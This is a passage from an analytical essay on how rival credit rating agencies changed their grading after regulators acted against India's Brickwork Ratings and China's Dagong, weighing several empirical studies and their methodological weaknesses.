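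However, the contest may end once the freed clients have settled with new agencies, and inflation could then fall to 0.2 notches throughout the market. In that case, Chu and Rysman's simulation might be right about the long run but not the first year or two. But agencies may find it awkward to downgrade clients they attracted with good grades, so the inflation could outlast the contest. A temporary suspension can also end before the market has settled. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* reports that smaller agencies raised their ratings both during China's suspension of Dagong and after Dagong came back, though studies of that episode disagree.

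Chu and Rysman also found that the distortion in real ratings shrank after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. This fits the prediction that leniency earns less when investors are suspicious, and suggests that a scandal can restrain agencies even if none loses its accreditation.

### Too few left to remove

The chance to win freed clients mainly tempts small evaluators to lower their standards. Large ones could instead become lenient if they believe that too few evaluators remain for the regulator to remove another.

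In the example at the start of this section, the large rival gains 4 from leniency and has a licence worth 100, so it stays strict only if it puts p above 4 per cent. Its initial estimate was 5 per cent. If it now sees more than a one-in-five chance that the regulator would back down rather than ban a firm of its size, p falls below 4 per cent and leniency becomes the better choice. Without the freed clients, when g was 2, that chance would have needed to exceed three in five. The freed clients and the doubt about the regulator's resolve therefore reinforce each other, and a fairly small doubt may be enough to make the rival lenient.

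The usual example is KPMG's deferred prosecution agreement of August 2005. The firm admitted to criminal wrongdoing over fraudulent tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, and stayed in business. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* interprets the agreement as a sign of reluctance to convict, and compares it with the American lawsuits against S&P and Moody's after the financial crisis, which ended in settlements that left both agencies intact.

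These cases don't show that other firms believed they were safe, though the firms could plausibly have drawn that conclusion. The prosecutors' reluctance is evidence about the authorities, but the argument depends on what the remaining firms believed and whether they then did worse work. KPMG's offence also concerned tax advice, so audit firms could learn little from its treatment about what would happen if they approved false accounts. KPMG also had to pay $456 million and admit guilt, so it did not escape punishment.

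The limited evidence from rating agencies goes against the idea. Mahapatro (2024), in *Regulating the Credit Ratings Market*, studied the action against Brickwork by comparing companies in industries where it had been strong with companies in industries where it had been weak. He repeated the comparison using only companies rated by India's three largest agencies, which together had 65 per cent of the market and seemed less likely to face a ban. Ratings still fell in the industries where Brickwork had been strong, even though those industries had the most clients to win. In China, however, Dagong was suspended for more than a year even though it was one of the three largest agencies that charge issuers, with about 15 per cent of the market in 2017.

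Neither country is a strong test of the argument, though. India had six other agencies. In China, the agencies outside the largest three rated about a quarter of corporate debt securities between 2006 and 2021, so the regulators could suspend Dagong and issuers would still have agencies to rate them. Rivals in a market with only three or four evaluators might still lower their standards, as the argument predicts.

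A regulator can also impose a partial ban instead of a fine or full removal. Under a 2015 settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, S&P stopped rating one class of commercial mortgage securities for a year and kept the rest of its business. Suppose a partial ban would cost an evaluator 20, and the evaluator thinks leniency raises the chance of one by 25 percentage points. The expected cost of leniency is then 5, the same as for a 5 per cent risk of losing a licence worth 100. A partial ban also leaves rivals with fewer freed clients to compete for.

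## The case that rivals become too harsh, and India's cancelled rating licence

Fear of revocation can also make an evaluator harsher than the evidence warrants. If a highly rated borrower goes bankrupt, investors lose money and the regulator may open an inquiry, but hardly anyone except the borrower complains when an agency marks down a borrower that then repays on time. A frightened agency can therefore protect itself by marking down every doubtful case.

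Suppose an agency puts a borrower's chance of failing at q. A missed failure would cost the agency L in expected penalties, and a false alarm would cost it C, mostly because annoyed clients leave. A favourable rating then has an expected cost of qL, and an unfavourable one (1 − q)C. The agency marks the borrower down if

q > C / (C + L).

If C is $1 million and L is $9 million, the cut-off is 10 per cent. If a rival's ban raises L to $49 million, the cut-off drops to 2 per cent. Every borrower whose risk lies between 2 and 10 per cent then loses its favourable rating, although nothing about the borrower has changed.

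Whether this is too harsh depends on where the agency's cut-off started. An agency that is very afraid of losing clients might have a C of 3, which puts its cut-off at 25 per cent. If the right cut-off for investors is 10 per cent, this agency is too lenient, and a ban that raises L to 27 moves it to exactly the right cut-off. The ban lowers grades in both examples but makes the agency too harsh only in the first.

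An agency could respond with better research, which would reduce both kinds of error, but research costs money and lowering a grade costs nothing. Competition normally limits the temptation to grade low, because a harsh agency loses clients. But if a ban frightens all the agencies at once, an unhappy client will find the same low grade elsewhere, so C falls and the cut-off drops further. Competition for the freed clients has the opposite effect, since it gives each agency more business to lose by being harsh.

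### One-sided penalties

The argument depends on regulators punishing missed failures much more than false alarms. Mahapatro, whose thesis on Brickwork is the main evidence for this view, takes that premise partly from a 2011 paper by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor on ratings and litigation risk. The Brickwork case supports the premise. SEBI's limits on default rates, like the Reserve Bank's, catch only ratings that are too high. SEBI's charges, as set out in the order of the Securities Appellate Tribunal (2023), ranged from unverified financial projections to late recognition of defaults, and none was that Brickwork had rated anyone too low.

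Earlier evidence comes from the United States, where the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the Securities and Exchange Commission impose sanctions on rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that agencies lowered their ratings after the Act and gave more false alarms. According to Mahapatro, the study found no clear fall in missed failures, so ratings became less accurate overall.

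The Act didn't remove any agency, so the agencies had no rival's former clients to compete for. This makes the result useful evidence of how fear affects agencies without that competition. But the Act also tried to make financial institutions rely less on ratings, which could have changed the agencies' behaviour in other ways.

### What happened to ratings in Brickwork's industries

Mahapatro studied a case in which an agency did lose most of its clients. Brickwork issued about 11 per cent of Indian ratings, but its share by industry ranged from almost nothing to 24 per cent. Mahapatro ranked 41 industries by that share and compared companies in the top third with those in the bottom third, before and after April 2021, when SEBI's inquiry recommended cancelling Brickwork's registration. He expected the top third to lose the most competition. He also expected SEBI to inspect ratings there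 more closely, because it had found more of Brickwork's faults in those industries.

The data cover 4,865 companies. The difference-in-differences estimates adjust for lasting differences between agencies, and most also adjust for each company's debt, profitability, sales growth and ability to pay its bills.

Ratings in the industries where Brickwork had been strong fell relative to those in other industries. Mahapatro describes the fall as one notch for one company in five. His tables show a slightly smaller fall of 0.15 notches, or 0.14 after the financial adjustments, which is closer to one notch for one company in seven.

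He then counted two kinds of error. A false alarm was a downgrade from investment grade, the safer half of the scale, to speculative grade that was not followed by a default within a year. A missed failure was an upgrade, or an unchanged investment-grade rating, that was followed by a default within a year. The table gives his estimates in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error calculated from his standard errors.

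| Companies compared | False alarms | Margin of error | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.6 | ±3.5 | −0.4 |
| Clients of the three largest agencies | +3.9 | ±3.9 | −0.4 |
| Without Brickwork's clients | +4.7 | ±3.3 | −0.3 |
| Industries where Brickwork was strongest | +6.7 | ±10.8 | −0.4 |
| Other affected industries | +3.4 | ±3.7 | −0.4 |

False alarms rose by 3.6 points from their normal 2.14 per cent of observations, an increase of 168 per cent, while missed failures fell by 0.4 points from their normal 2.48 per cent, a drop of 16 per cent. These percentage changes make the trade-off look worse than it is because they have different bases. Per 1,000 ratings, the agencies gave about 36 more false alarms and missed 4 fewer failures, which is an improvement if a missed failure is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

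The exchange may well be worthwhile for a lender. Suppose a bank loses 60 when a borrower defaults on a loan of 100, and gives up a profit of 3 when it turns away a sound borrower. Catching 4 more failures saves the bank 240, while turning away 36 sound borrowers costs it 108. The exchange is worse for those 36 borrowers, who are refused loans they would have repaid. Mahapatro calls the agencies' behaviour pessimistic but does not try to determine whether the exchange did more harm than good.

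### Problems with the error counts

By this definition, even a well-judged downgrade usually counts as a false alarm. If 10 per cent of companies that have just dropped to speculative grade default within a year, then 90 out of 100 perfectly accurate downgrades count as false alarms. The rise of 3.6 points may therefore mostly reflect a larger number of downgrades. To show that agencies had become less discriminating, Mahapatro would need to find that a smaller share of downgraded companies later defaulted, and he doesn't report that share. He acknowledges that other studies usually follow companies for two or three years, but his data ended too soon for that.

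His measure of default is also narrow. It comes from a credit bureau's list of companies against which banks had begun legal recovery of loans above ₹1 crore. A company that had stopped paying is not counted as a default if its bank had not yet taken legal action.

The margins of error are probably too small as well. The calculation allows for companies in one industry having similar results in the same quarter, but it treats each quarter as independent, so a hotel slump that lasted three quarters would count as three separate slumps. The main results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a stricter calculation could make them fail it.

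Two of the checks are more reassuring. False alarms rose at least as much when Mahapatro left out Brickwork's former clients. This counts against the objection that rivals were only correcting Brickwork's inflated grades, or knew too little about these clients to rate them highly. The increase was slightly larger without them, which might mean that rivals treated them more gently than their own clients, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

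The similar result for clients of the three largest agencies is also reassuring, but it is less direct evidence than it sounds. The sample consists of companies that at least one of the three had rated before the event, so some of the ratings may come from smaller agencies that rated the same companies.

### Fear of SEBI or weaker competition

Brickwork's decline could also have lowered grades by weakening competition, since companies with one fewer agency to approach would find it harder to shop for a generous rating. Mahapatro split the affected industries at the median of Brickwork's share to separate this effect from fear of SEBI. He reasoned that the upper half had lost more competition, so harsher ratings there would point to weaker competition, while harsher ratings in the lower half would point to fear. The increase in false alarms was statistically significant only in the lower half,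 and only by a looser standard than usual. He concludes that fear caused at least part of the change.

The numbers only weakly support this conclusion. The estimated increase is about twice as large in the upper half as in the lower half. The upper half's estimate is statistically insignificant only because it is so imprecise, and the difference between the halves is well within the margin of error. Missed failures fell by the same amount in both halves.

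The split also conflicts with the reasoning behind the main comparison. If SEBI was likely to look hardest at the industries where Brickwork had been strongest, fear and lost competition should both have peaked in the upper half, so dividing industries by Brickwork's share can't separate their effects. Any fear that was the same in every industry would also cancel out of the main comparison, because the same agencies rated both groups.

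### The pandemic as a rival explanation

Also in April 2021, India's second wave of Covid-19 overwhelmed its hospitals, and states closed businesses again. The Reserve Bank had already let borrowers postpone repayments from March to August 2020, and the government had suspended new insolvency cases over defaults that arose in the year from late March 2020. In May 2021 the Reserve Bank opened another round of loan restructuring for small businesses.

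A pandemic combined with loan relief could produce the same pattern as fear of SEBI. Suppose agencies see ten hotel companies in serious trouble and downgrade them all. Without relief, five would default within a year, but with relief only one does, so false alarms rise from five to nine. Relief also rescues some troubled companies that the agencies had failed to downgrade, so missed failures fall. The agencies did nothing wrong in downgrading the ten companies, and SEBI need not have influenced them.

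This explains the results only if the pandemic, or the relief, affected Brickwork's industries differently from the others after April 2021. Mahapatro doesn't test for such a difference, though some of his checks are relevant. When he reweighted the companies so that the two groups matched on size, cash, sales growth and profitability, false alarms still rose by 3.5 points. But it is hard to predict from a company's past accounts how a new lockdown will affect it.

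He also checked whether the groups had begun to diverge before the event and found no significant difference, but the check is weak. For the quarter just before the event, the margin of error on false alarms is about 7 points either way, which is larger than the effect he was trying to confirm. The check also shows missed failures already 1.3 points lower in Brickwork's industries in that quarter, compared with 0.8 points lower afterwards. The earlier gap is not statistically different from zero, but it gives little reason to think that the fall began with SEBI's recommendation. No check of earlier quarters could rule out a shock that arrived in the same month as the recommendation.

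The pandemic is therefore a serious alternative explanation, especially for the error counts, which depend on when banks chose to take legal action against borrowers. A better test would compare industries that suffered similar lockdown losses but where Brickwork's market share differed.

### The effect on borrowing costs

If agencies mark down sound companies, those companies should pay more for credit, because Indian banks must hold more capital against loans to companies with lower ratings. Mahapatro estimates that interest costs in the affected industries rose by 4.5 percentage points from an average of 17.5 per cent, an increase of about 25 per cent.

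The estimated increase is implausibly large, though its direction is plausible. Ratings fell by only 0.14 notches on average, so if the downgrades caused the whole increase, a one-notch downgrade would add more than 30 percentage points to a company's interest rate. The problem may be the measure, which divides the interest a company pays by the bank loans it had outstanding a year earlier. A company that owed 100, borrowed another 50 and paid 10 per cent on everything would appear to pay 15 per cent. The median company in the data paid 9.5 per cent, so a few extreme cases probably pull up the average. The estimate is also unstable, since it was 8.2 points before the financial adjustments.

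### How the cancellation came undone

SEBI took almost three years to cancel Brickwork's registration after inspecting it. It inspected the company with the Reserve Bank in January 2020, and its inquiry recommended cancellation in April 2021. By July, according to Lokmat Times, Brickwork was challenging the recommendation in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that it had not had a proper hearing, and the court stopped SEBI from concluding the case.

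SEBI then went to India's Supreme Court, which put the High Court's order on hold, according to Legal Era's *Supreme Court allows SEBI to conclude proceedings cancelling Brickwork Ratings' licence*. The Supreme Court only let SEBI finish the proceedings. SEBI had yet to make its decision, so Mahapatro is wrong to write that the court ruled in favour of that decision.

The cancellation, when it came, lasted eight days before the appeal tribunal suspended it. The table shows how often Brickwork's position changed after that.

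| Date | Decision | Could Brickwork take new clients under SEBI's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | SEBI's inquiry recommends cancellation | Yes |
| 6 October 2022 | SEBI cancels the registration | No |
| 14 October 2022 | The tribunal stays the cancellation | No |
| 6 June 2023 | The tribunal quashes the cancellation | Yes |
| 13 September 2023 | SEBI imposes a lighter penalty | No |
| 26 March 2024 | SEBI lifts the restriction | Yes |

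Deccan Chronicle's *Sebi cancels Brickwork Ratings registration* reports Brickwork's defence that it had made more than 9,000 ratings and the inquiry had criticised only 15 cases. Inspectors look at a sample, so those figures don't give an error rate. But the Securities Appellate Tribunal also thought the case was weak. It found that, after appeals, only two faults had recurred across the three inspections. Brickwork had been late to recognise one default in each inspection, and in two of them it had failed to keep commercial staff apart from the people who decided ratings. In one instance, a founder who sat on the rating committee attended a meeting where a bank was granted a lower fee.

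The tribunal also objected to SEBI's use of evidence from outside the charges. SEBI had mentioned Brickwork's default rates and a fourth inspection in its order and called them incidental, but the tribunal believed they had influenced the decision. It told SEBI to choose a lighter penalty and to take into account that Brickwork had already spent months without new clients. SEBI asked for a review, which the Securities Appellate Tribunal (2023) dismissed that July.

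By then Brickwork had brought in new managers and automated some of its procedures. SEBI acknowledged the changes but doubted they would work, according to Mondaq (2023). That doubt helps explain why it again barred Brickwork from taking new clients. The bar ended on 26 March 2024, and Brickwork Ratings says it had met all of SEBI's conditions by then.

The Reserve Bank of India had its own ban on fresh Brickwork ratings, which it kept in place until July 2024. Bank loans account for most of the debt that Indian agencies rate. So although the tribunal's ruling and SEBI's order of March 2024 each let Brickwork sign up clients again, it still couldn't offer new clients the bank-loan ratings that most of them needed.

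### What the other agencies were reacting to

Brickwork survived, although Mahapatro subtitled his study *Evidence from the Death of a Rating Agency*. His figures show that it lost its clients well before SEBI ordered it to close. Its market share fell from 11 per cent in April 2021 to 1 per cent in October 2022, although it was still registered and could legally take new business throughout that period. Companies had good reason to leave early, because a rating from an agency that might soon close could become useless to their banks.

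Mahapatro appears to number his quarters by India's financial year, which starts in April. If so, his error counts cover ratings from October 2020 to March 2022, ending six months before the cancellation. They would therefore reflect how agencies behaved while SEBI was threatening a competitor, a court was restraining SEBI and the competitor's clients were leaving. His data on rating levels run to March 2023, so they include the cancellation and the stay, but he treats everything after April 2021 as one period.

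The study therefore can't show how rivals respond to a completed revocation. If fear did make them harsher, a recommendation to revoke was enough to cause it. Brickwork had few clients left by the time its licence was cancelled in October 2022, so any competition for them had mostly taken place already.

Brickwork's losses also suggest that the threat of revocation can deter leniency even when appeals often succeed. In the earlier example, a licence was worth 100 and the risk of revocation was 5 per cent. Leniency became profitable once courts overturned two out of three revocations, because its expected cost fell to about 1.7 against a gain of 2. But suppose an evaluator that wins its appeal still loses nine tenths of its income for four years, roughly the time between SEBI's recommendation on Brickwork and the end of the Reserve Bank's restrictions. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that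 costs it about 29. The expected cost of leniency then rises to 2.6, which exceeds the gain of 2, so staying strict is again the better choice.

The appeal would still have made the threat weaker than it looked in 2021, which suggests a way to test the explanations. If agencies had become harsh because they feared SEBI, false alarms in Brickwork's old industries should have eased after the tribunal's ruling in June 2023. If the pandemic and loan relief were responsible, false alarms should have eased as the relief ran out, regardless of the ruling.

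## China's suspension of the rating agency Dagong: studies that disagree

Chinese regulators suspended Dagong Global Credit Rating in August 2018 with little public warning. Researchers can compare ratings before and after the ban because it has a clear date, whereas Brickwork had lost most of its clients during a long legal dispute before its accreditation was cancelled. At least four groups have made the comparison for Dagong. One concludes that smaller rivals relaxed their standards to win business, and three find signs that ratings improved.

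### What Dagong sold

Dagong sold advice to the companies it rated. Yicai Global's *Dagong Global Bumped Up Bond Issuers Ratings for a Bonus, CSRC Charges* reports consulting fees of about 9 million yuan per contract, when an agency normally charged about 100,000 yuan to rate a company. Dagong raised one client, Neoglory, from AA to AA+ two working days after Neoglory paid. Another client, Nantong Sanjian, got the same upgrade a few months after signing a consulting contract.

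Even at that price, the client could save more than it paid. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* cites an estimate that moving from AA to AA+ saved a company 0.428 percentage points of interest a year, or 6.42 million yuan on a bond of average size. Those savings would cover a fee of 9 million yuan in about 17 months, and the average bond ran for five years. The higher grade also opened the bond to money-market funds, which could hold only bonds rated AA+ or above.

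Caixin's *Major Chinese Credit Rating Firm Hit by Business Ban* reports that an internal whistleblower alerted regulators, two of which inspected Dagong together in July 2018. On 17 August the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) barred the agency for a year from rating bonds sold on the stock exchanges. The National Association of Financial Market Institutional Investors (NAFMII), an industry body under the central bank, imposed a similar ban in the interbank market, where banks and other institutions trade debt. Caixin called the punishment the harshest regulators had imposed on a major intermediary.

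The official reasons concerned Dagong's conduct more than its grades. DW's *China suspends Dagong ratings agency* (2018) reports that NAFMII objected to the consulting and accused Dagong of giving it false information during the investigation. The CSRC also complained of misuse of the company seal, "chaotic management", unqualified executives and faulty rating models. A rival that sold no consulting could have concluded that it had little to fear, even if its grades were as generous as Dagong's. The ban may therefore have raised the perceived risk of selling advice more than it raised p, the extra risk from lenient grading.

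Dagong's clients also became available to rivals only gradually. Dagong could keep reviewing its ratings of existing clients with bonds outstanding, but it couldn't rate new bonds, so a client that wanted to issue more needed another agency. Rivals did not know whether or when Dagong would return. In April 2019 China Reform Holdings, a state-owned investment company, took control of Dagong, and the agency resumed business that November.

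### A benchmark that does not compete for clients

*Punishment on the Rating Agencies*, a 2022 draft, measures how other agencies reacted by using as a benchmark the ratings of China Bond Rating, an agency that NAFMII set up in 2010. Neither fear of the regulators nor competition for Dagong's clients should affect these ratings. Investors pay for the agency's research through subscriptions, it rates bonds only after their sale, and regulators don't use its ratings to decide whether a company may issue debt. It therefore has little reason to please issuers.

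The study covers 2,121 companies that both China Bond Rating and at least one agency paid by issuers rated. It divides the ratings into three periods of about 15 months each: before the ban, during it, and after Dagong's return. The researchers converted grades to a five-step scale, on which AAA is 5, AA+ is 4, AA is 3, AA- is 2 and everything lower is 1. If an agency raises a company from AA to AA+ while China Bond Rating leaves its own grade alone, the agency has become one step more generous.

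The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows how far each group's grades were above China Bond Rating's for the same companies, and how many more missed failures each group had per 1,000 ratings. In the study, a missed failure is a rating of AA+ or above for a company that defaults within a year.

| | Before the ban | During the ban | After Dagong's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagong's grades, steps above | 2.31 | 1.59 | 2.30 |
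| Two large rivals' grades, steps above | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| Smaller rivals' grades, steps above | 1.84 | 2.19 | 2.36 |
| Dagong's extra missed failures | 45 | 23 | 32 |
| Two large rivals' extra missed failures | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Smaller rivals' extra missed failures | 7 | 24 | 35 |

Dagong cut its grades by an average of 0.72 steps during the ban and raised them by almost as much when it returned. Its two large rivals, China Chengxin and China Lianhe, cut theirs by an average of 0.179 steps, equivalent to a one-step cut for about one company in six, and later reversed about a third of that.

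The smaller agencies instead raised their grades by 0.358 steps during the ban and by another 0.168 after Dagong came back. By the end they were slightly more generous, relative to China Bond Rating, than Dagong had been before its suspension. Their missed failures rose by 17 per 1,000 ratings during the ban, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 10. The further rise of 11 after Dagong's return is less certain, as is the fall of 6 at the large rivals during the ban.

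This matches the earlier example of a large and a small rival, where only the large one had enough to lose. The timing also fits, because the researchers found no significant change in any group's grades when they treated the ban as if it had begun six or nine months earlier. The smaller agencies' grades were therefore probably not already rising before the ban.

### How far to trust the estimates

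The five-step scale does not separate the lowest ratings in the sample. A and BBB, for example, both fall on the bottom step. At least a quarter of all the ratings are on that step, and the averages imply that at least two fifths of China Bond Rating's are. If a company's finances worsen, and China Bond Rating cuts it from A to BBB while another agency cuts it from AA to AA-, the scale records only the second cut. The other agency then appears to have become stricter, even though both reacted to the same news. This could explain some of the fall at Dagong and the large rivals.

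The floor could also exaggerate the smaller agencies' leniency, but only if their clients were getting safer. An upgrade by China Bond Rating from BBB to A would not register, so a matching upgrade by a smaller agency would look like inflation. This explanation seems unlikely because missed failures at the smaller agencies went up.

The count of missed failures has a different weakness. Suppose a small agency rates 100 companies AA+ and China Bond Rating rates them A. If defaults among them rise from one to three, so do the small agency's missed failures. China Bond Rating's stay at zero because it never rated these companies favourably. The small agency then looks worse in the comparison by two missed failures, even though it changed no grades.

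Regulators imposed the ban during a wave of bond defaults, so this may well have happened. The large rivals' missed failures did not rise in the same period, but the smaller agencies probably had weaker clients. China Bond Rating gave those clients an average of 1.62 on the five-step scale, compared with 2.27 for the large rivals' clients. The rise in the smaller agencies' grades is therefore better evidence of leniency than the rise in their missed failures.

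The false-alarm figures are the least reliable. The study defines a false alarm as a rating of A+ or lower on a company that doesn't default within a year. Defaults were rare, so nearly all of China Bond Rating's many low ratings should count, yet the study reports that false alarms made up less than 0.5 per cent of all ratings. It estimates that Dagong issued 23 more false alarms per 1,000 ratings during the ban, with almost no change at the other agencies. But without knowing what the researchers counted, it is hard to say whether any agency became too harsh.

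The draft has other slips. According to the text, missed failures at the smaller agencies became less likely after the ban, but the estimates show an increase. One column implies that Dagong ended up 0.7 steps more generous than it began, which contradicts the separate before-and-after estimates and the agency's average grades of about 4.3, 3.5 and 4.15 in the three periods.

China Bond Rating is a reasonable but imperfect benchmark. Zhang, Pan and Zhu (2021), in *发行人产权性质、付费模式与债券评级质量*, point out that an investor-paid agency such as China Bond Rating is more independent but has less access to inside information. They found that its ratings, compared with those of issuer-paid agencies, were less informative for private companies than for state-owned ones, though it adjusted them more promptly. The weakness for private companies matters less here because 84 per cent of the ratings in the Dagong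 study are of state-owned companies.

The benchmark may also influence the agencies it is used to measure. *Information asymmetry and credit rating* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) found that other agencies inflated their ratings less after China Bond Rating entered the market. An agency is less able to inflate a rating when it knows investors can look up an independent one. If so, the smaller agencies may have been even more generous to companies that China Bond Rating didn't cover, which the study that uses this benchmark leaves out.

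### Studies that find better ratings

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Punish One to Warn Others*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the rivals. They found that after the suspension, other agencies issued more downgrades, missed fewer failures and changed their ratings less erratically. Investors also relied more on ratings when buying new bonds. They think the agencies improved because further intervention could threaten their market power. The improvement was concentrated in the short and medium term, which suggests that the fear of intervention wore off.

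Harsher grading alone could explain both the downgrades and the fall in missed failures. Still, the result contradicts the idea that competition for Dagong's clients lowered standards across the market.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Wu and his co-authors' main finding is about the other agencies as a whole. In *Punishment on the Rating Agencies*, the large rivals account for about three times as many ratings as the smaller ones. Weighting the two groups' changes by their number of ratings gives an average fall of about 0.05 steps during the ban. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that rivals had become slightly stricter and miss that the smaller agencies had become more lenient.

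But the error counts still disagree after pooling. The same calculation shows almost no change in missed failures, whereas Wu and colleagues found a fall. The two studies may have used different companies, periods or definitions of default, and any of these could affect the result when only about one rating in a hundred is a missed failure.

### Whether investors trusted the ratings more

Another way to judge ratings is by how much investors rely on them. If a high grade has come to mean more, investors should accept a lower interest rate for it. Xie (2024), in *Regulatory Shock and the Effect of Credit Ratings on Bond Financing Cost*, tested this with 4,468 newly issued bonds. Before the action against Dagong, a grade one notch higher went with a yield spread over government bonds about 0.56 percentage points lower. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.87 points.

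The link strengthened most for agencies with a poor reputation, by an extra 0.12 points. This counts against the view that the weaker agencies lowered their standards, although an agency's reputation isn't the same as its size. Investors may have assumed, perhaps wrongly, that these agencies had the most to fear from regulators and had therefore improved the most. Bond prices show what investors believed when they bought, so testing whether the ratings deserved their trust requires data on defaults.

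A general loss of confidence in weak borrowers would also widen the gap in interest rates between high and low grades, even if every agency worked as before. Four days before the ban, a company linked to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps failed to repay a 500 million yuan bond. It was the first default on a bond from a government-linked investment vehicle, and Shanghai Brilliance, one of the smaller agencies, had rated the company AA. Investors who now doubted that the state would rescue such borrowers would have demanded more interest from the riskier ones.

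Some of Xie's other results fit this explanation. The yield advantage of AAA bonds over those rated AA or lower grew from about 1.3 to 2.0 points, while that of AA+ bonds grew only from 0.5 to 0.8. A rush towards the safest bonds would have this effect. The link between grades and yields had also varied significantly between periods before the ban, and Xie had no unaffected group of agencies for comparison.

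Xie found that ratings corresponded more closely to companies' liquidity and default risk after Dagong's suspension. A change in investors' mood alone would not explain this, so the finding supports the view that at least some agencies did better work.

*Punishment on the Rating Agencies* also found that yields followed grades more closely during the ban. Because this change was statistically significant only for the large agencies, the paper concludes that investors could tell the improving large agencies from the deteriorating small ones. But the estimates for the two groups are almost identical. Each step up the rating scale cut the yield by an extra 0.137 points at the large agencies and 0.133 at the small ones, though the second figure is less precise. After Dagong's return, the link between grades and yields weakened for both groups, which fits with Wu and his co-authors' finding that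 the improvement was temporary.

Investors reacted more to upgrades during the ban, perhaps because they thought an agency would need better grounds to raise a rating while regulators were watching. In the week around an upgrade, the price of a company's bonds rose by an average of 0.17 per cent relative to similar bonds, compared with 0.07 per cent before the ban. The fall in price around a downgrade hardly changed at first, going from 4.25 per cent to 4.48 per cent.

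### The response of rated companies

The ban may also have changed the accounts on which agencies base their ratings. Lin, Xia and Zhong (2024), in *Spillover Effects of Reputational Shocks in the Credit Rating Industry*, studied listed companies from 2017 to 2019. After the ban, companies with ratings did more earnings management (using accounting choices or the timing of transactions to make profits look better). The increase was mostly short-lived and was greater at companies that already had trouble raising money.

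Lin and his co-authors argue that the scandal made investors doubt ratings, so companies tried to reassure them with better-looking profits. This seems to have worked, since companies that did it got more credit from banks and bond investors, but they also faced a greater risk of poor results later.

Flattering accounts complicate the other studies, because an agency that applies the same standards to them will give higher grades and miss more failures. The smaller agencies' clients may have had more trouble raising money and therefore more reason to flatter their accounts. If so, part of the agencies' apparent leniency came from their clients' accounts. Comparing the agencies' grades with China Bond Rating's should remove some of this effect, because China Bond Rating reads the same published accounts. But the floor of the five-step scale would hide many of its upgrades.

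Lin and colleagues also report that rating quality improved after the penalty. Three studies, including this one, find some evidence of improvement, and a fourth finds it only among the large agencies. This count has limited value because only the fourth study separates large rivals from small ones, and it found that the small ones got worse.

### The freed clients are missing

The main argument for laxity concerns the clients that Dagong could no longer serve, but *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* largely leaves them out. To rule out changes in the mix of clients, it includes only companies that the same agency rated in both of the periods compared. This excludes any company that left Dagong for a smaller agency during the ban, because the smaller agency had not rated it before.

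This restriction is a sensible way to check whether an agency changed its treatment of a given company. Without it, the smaller agencies' average grade could have risen because they gained sounder clients from Dagong, even if they had not become more lenient. But the restriction also means that the rise of 0.358 steps measures only how the smaller agencies treated companies they already rated, not what they offered to Dagong's clients.

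Competition could still explain the rise if the smaller agencies had to give existing clients the same generous grades as Dagong's former clients, or if other agencies competing for those clients also made offers to existing ones. In either case, Dagong's former clients probably got terms at least as generous as existing clients did, so the study would understate the leniency. But the smaller agencies might also have raised their grades for unrelated reasons, such as wanting to start rating larger borrowers.

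A direct test would follow each company that left Dagong. Researchers could compare its first grade from the new agency with its last grade from Dagong, and with China Bond Rating's grades on both dates. They could also check whether companies facing a likely downgrade were more inclined to choose a small agency. The ban would have moved the leniency to other agencies if they matched Dagong's inflated grades, and competition for Dagong's clients would have increased it if they offered higher ones.

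### Other events in the same years

The agencies also faced pressures other than the ban. In September 2018 analysts already expected regulators to do more to raise the quality of ratings (Wang 2018, *Quality of ratings highlighted by authorities*). In January 2019 S&P won approval to rate Chinese domestic bonds, and the central bank predicted that foreign competition would make local agencies improve, the South China Morning Post reported. The large rivals may have become stricter partly for these reasons, and the smaller ones may have felt they had to win clients before S&P did.

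The period after Dagong's return is even harder to interpret. It runs from December 2019 to March 2021, so it includes the start of the pandemic and the November 2020 default of Yongcheng Coal, a state-owned company rated AAA. Two more agencies were penalized in December 2020, and one of them, China Chengxin, received a ban, as Caixin's *China Chengxin Hit With Business Ban in Yongcheng Coal Default* (2020) reports. *Punishment on the Rating Agencies* treats the restraint of Dagong's two large rivals in this period as a lasting effect of Dagong's suspension. But China Chengxin was one of those rivals, and its restraint toward the end of the period may have been a response to its own penalty.

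The estimates for the ban itself are more reliable because their data end before these events. But they still include the effects of anything else regulators said and did at the time, along with the effect of suspending Dagong.

### Ratings in 2025 and the pressure of 2026

Chinese ratings did not become much more varied after the suspension. In 2018 domestic agencies rated more than 90 per cent of bond issuers AA or above. In the first quarter of 2025 the figure was 96.1 per cent for issuers of non-financial corporate debt, according to Caixin's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning*. The figures are not strictly comparable, because reforms in 2021 made many ratings voluntary. By 2024, 63.7 per cent of corporate bond issuance had no issuer rating, and the companies that still paid for one presumably expected a good grade.

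Bond prices suggest that many of the top grades were too high. At the end of 2025, agencies rated 30 per cent of issuers AAA, but market prices implied that only about 14 per cent deserved it, according to Caijing magazine's *高评级信用债，还能挤出多少泡沫？* (2026). An agency employee told the magazine that after talks with an issuer's managers, agencies sometimes raised its grade by one to three levels, citing the support it could expect from its local government or state owner. Agencies also considered that if they refused a company an AAA, it could probably get one from a competitor.

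In April 2026 regulators pressed the whole rating industry. Fifteen agencies, including Dagong, attended a meeting in Beijing about inflated ratings, according to Reuters' *China presses credit graders to improve bond rating quality, sources say* (2026). The central bank also pushed agencies to reduce the number of AAA ratings. The Standard's *China asset managers review bond holdings as regulators curb AAA rating glut* (2026) reports that issuers whose bonds yielded over 2 percentage points more than government debt were particularly at risk of losing their AAA ratings. Officials inspected agencies in at least one region and found, among other problems, that the agencies were poaching each other's business.

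Reuters (2026) reported that the brokerage China Securities counted 28 downgrades by 26 June, compared with nine in all of 2025. Only one company defaulted for the first time in the first half of the year, according to Dagong's *2026 年上半年债券市场分析报告* (2026), so a surge in defaults doesn't explain the increase.

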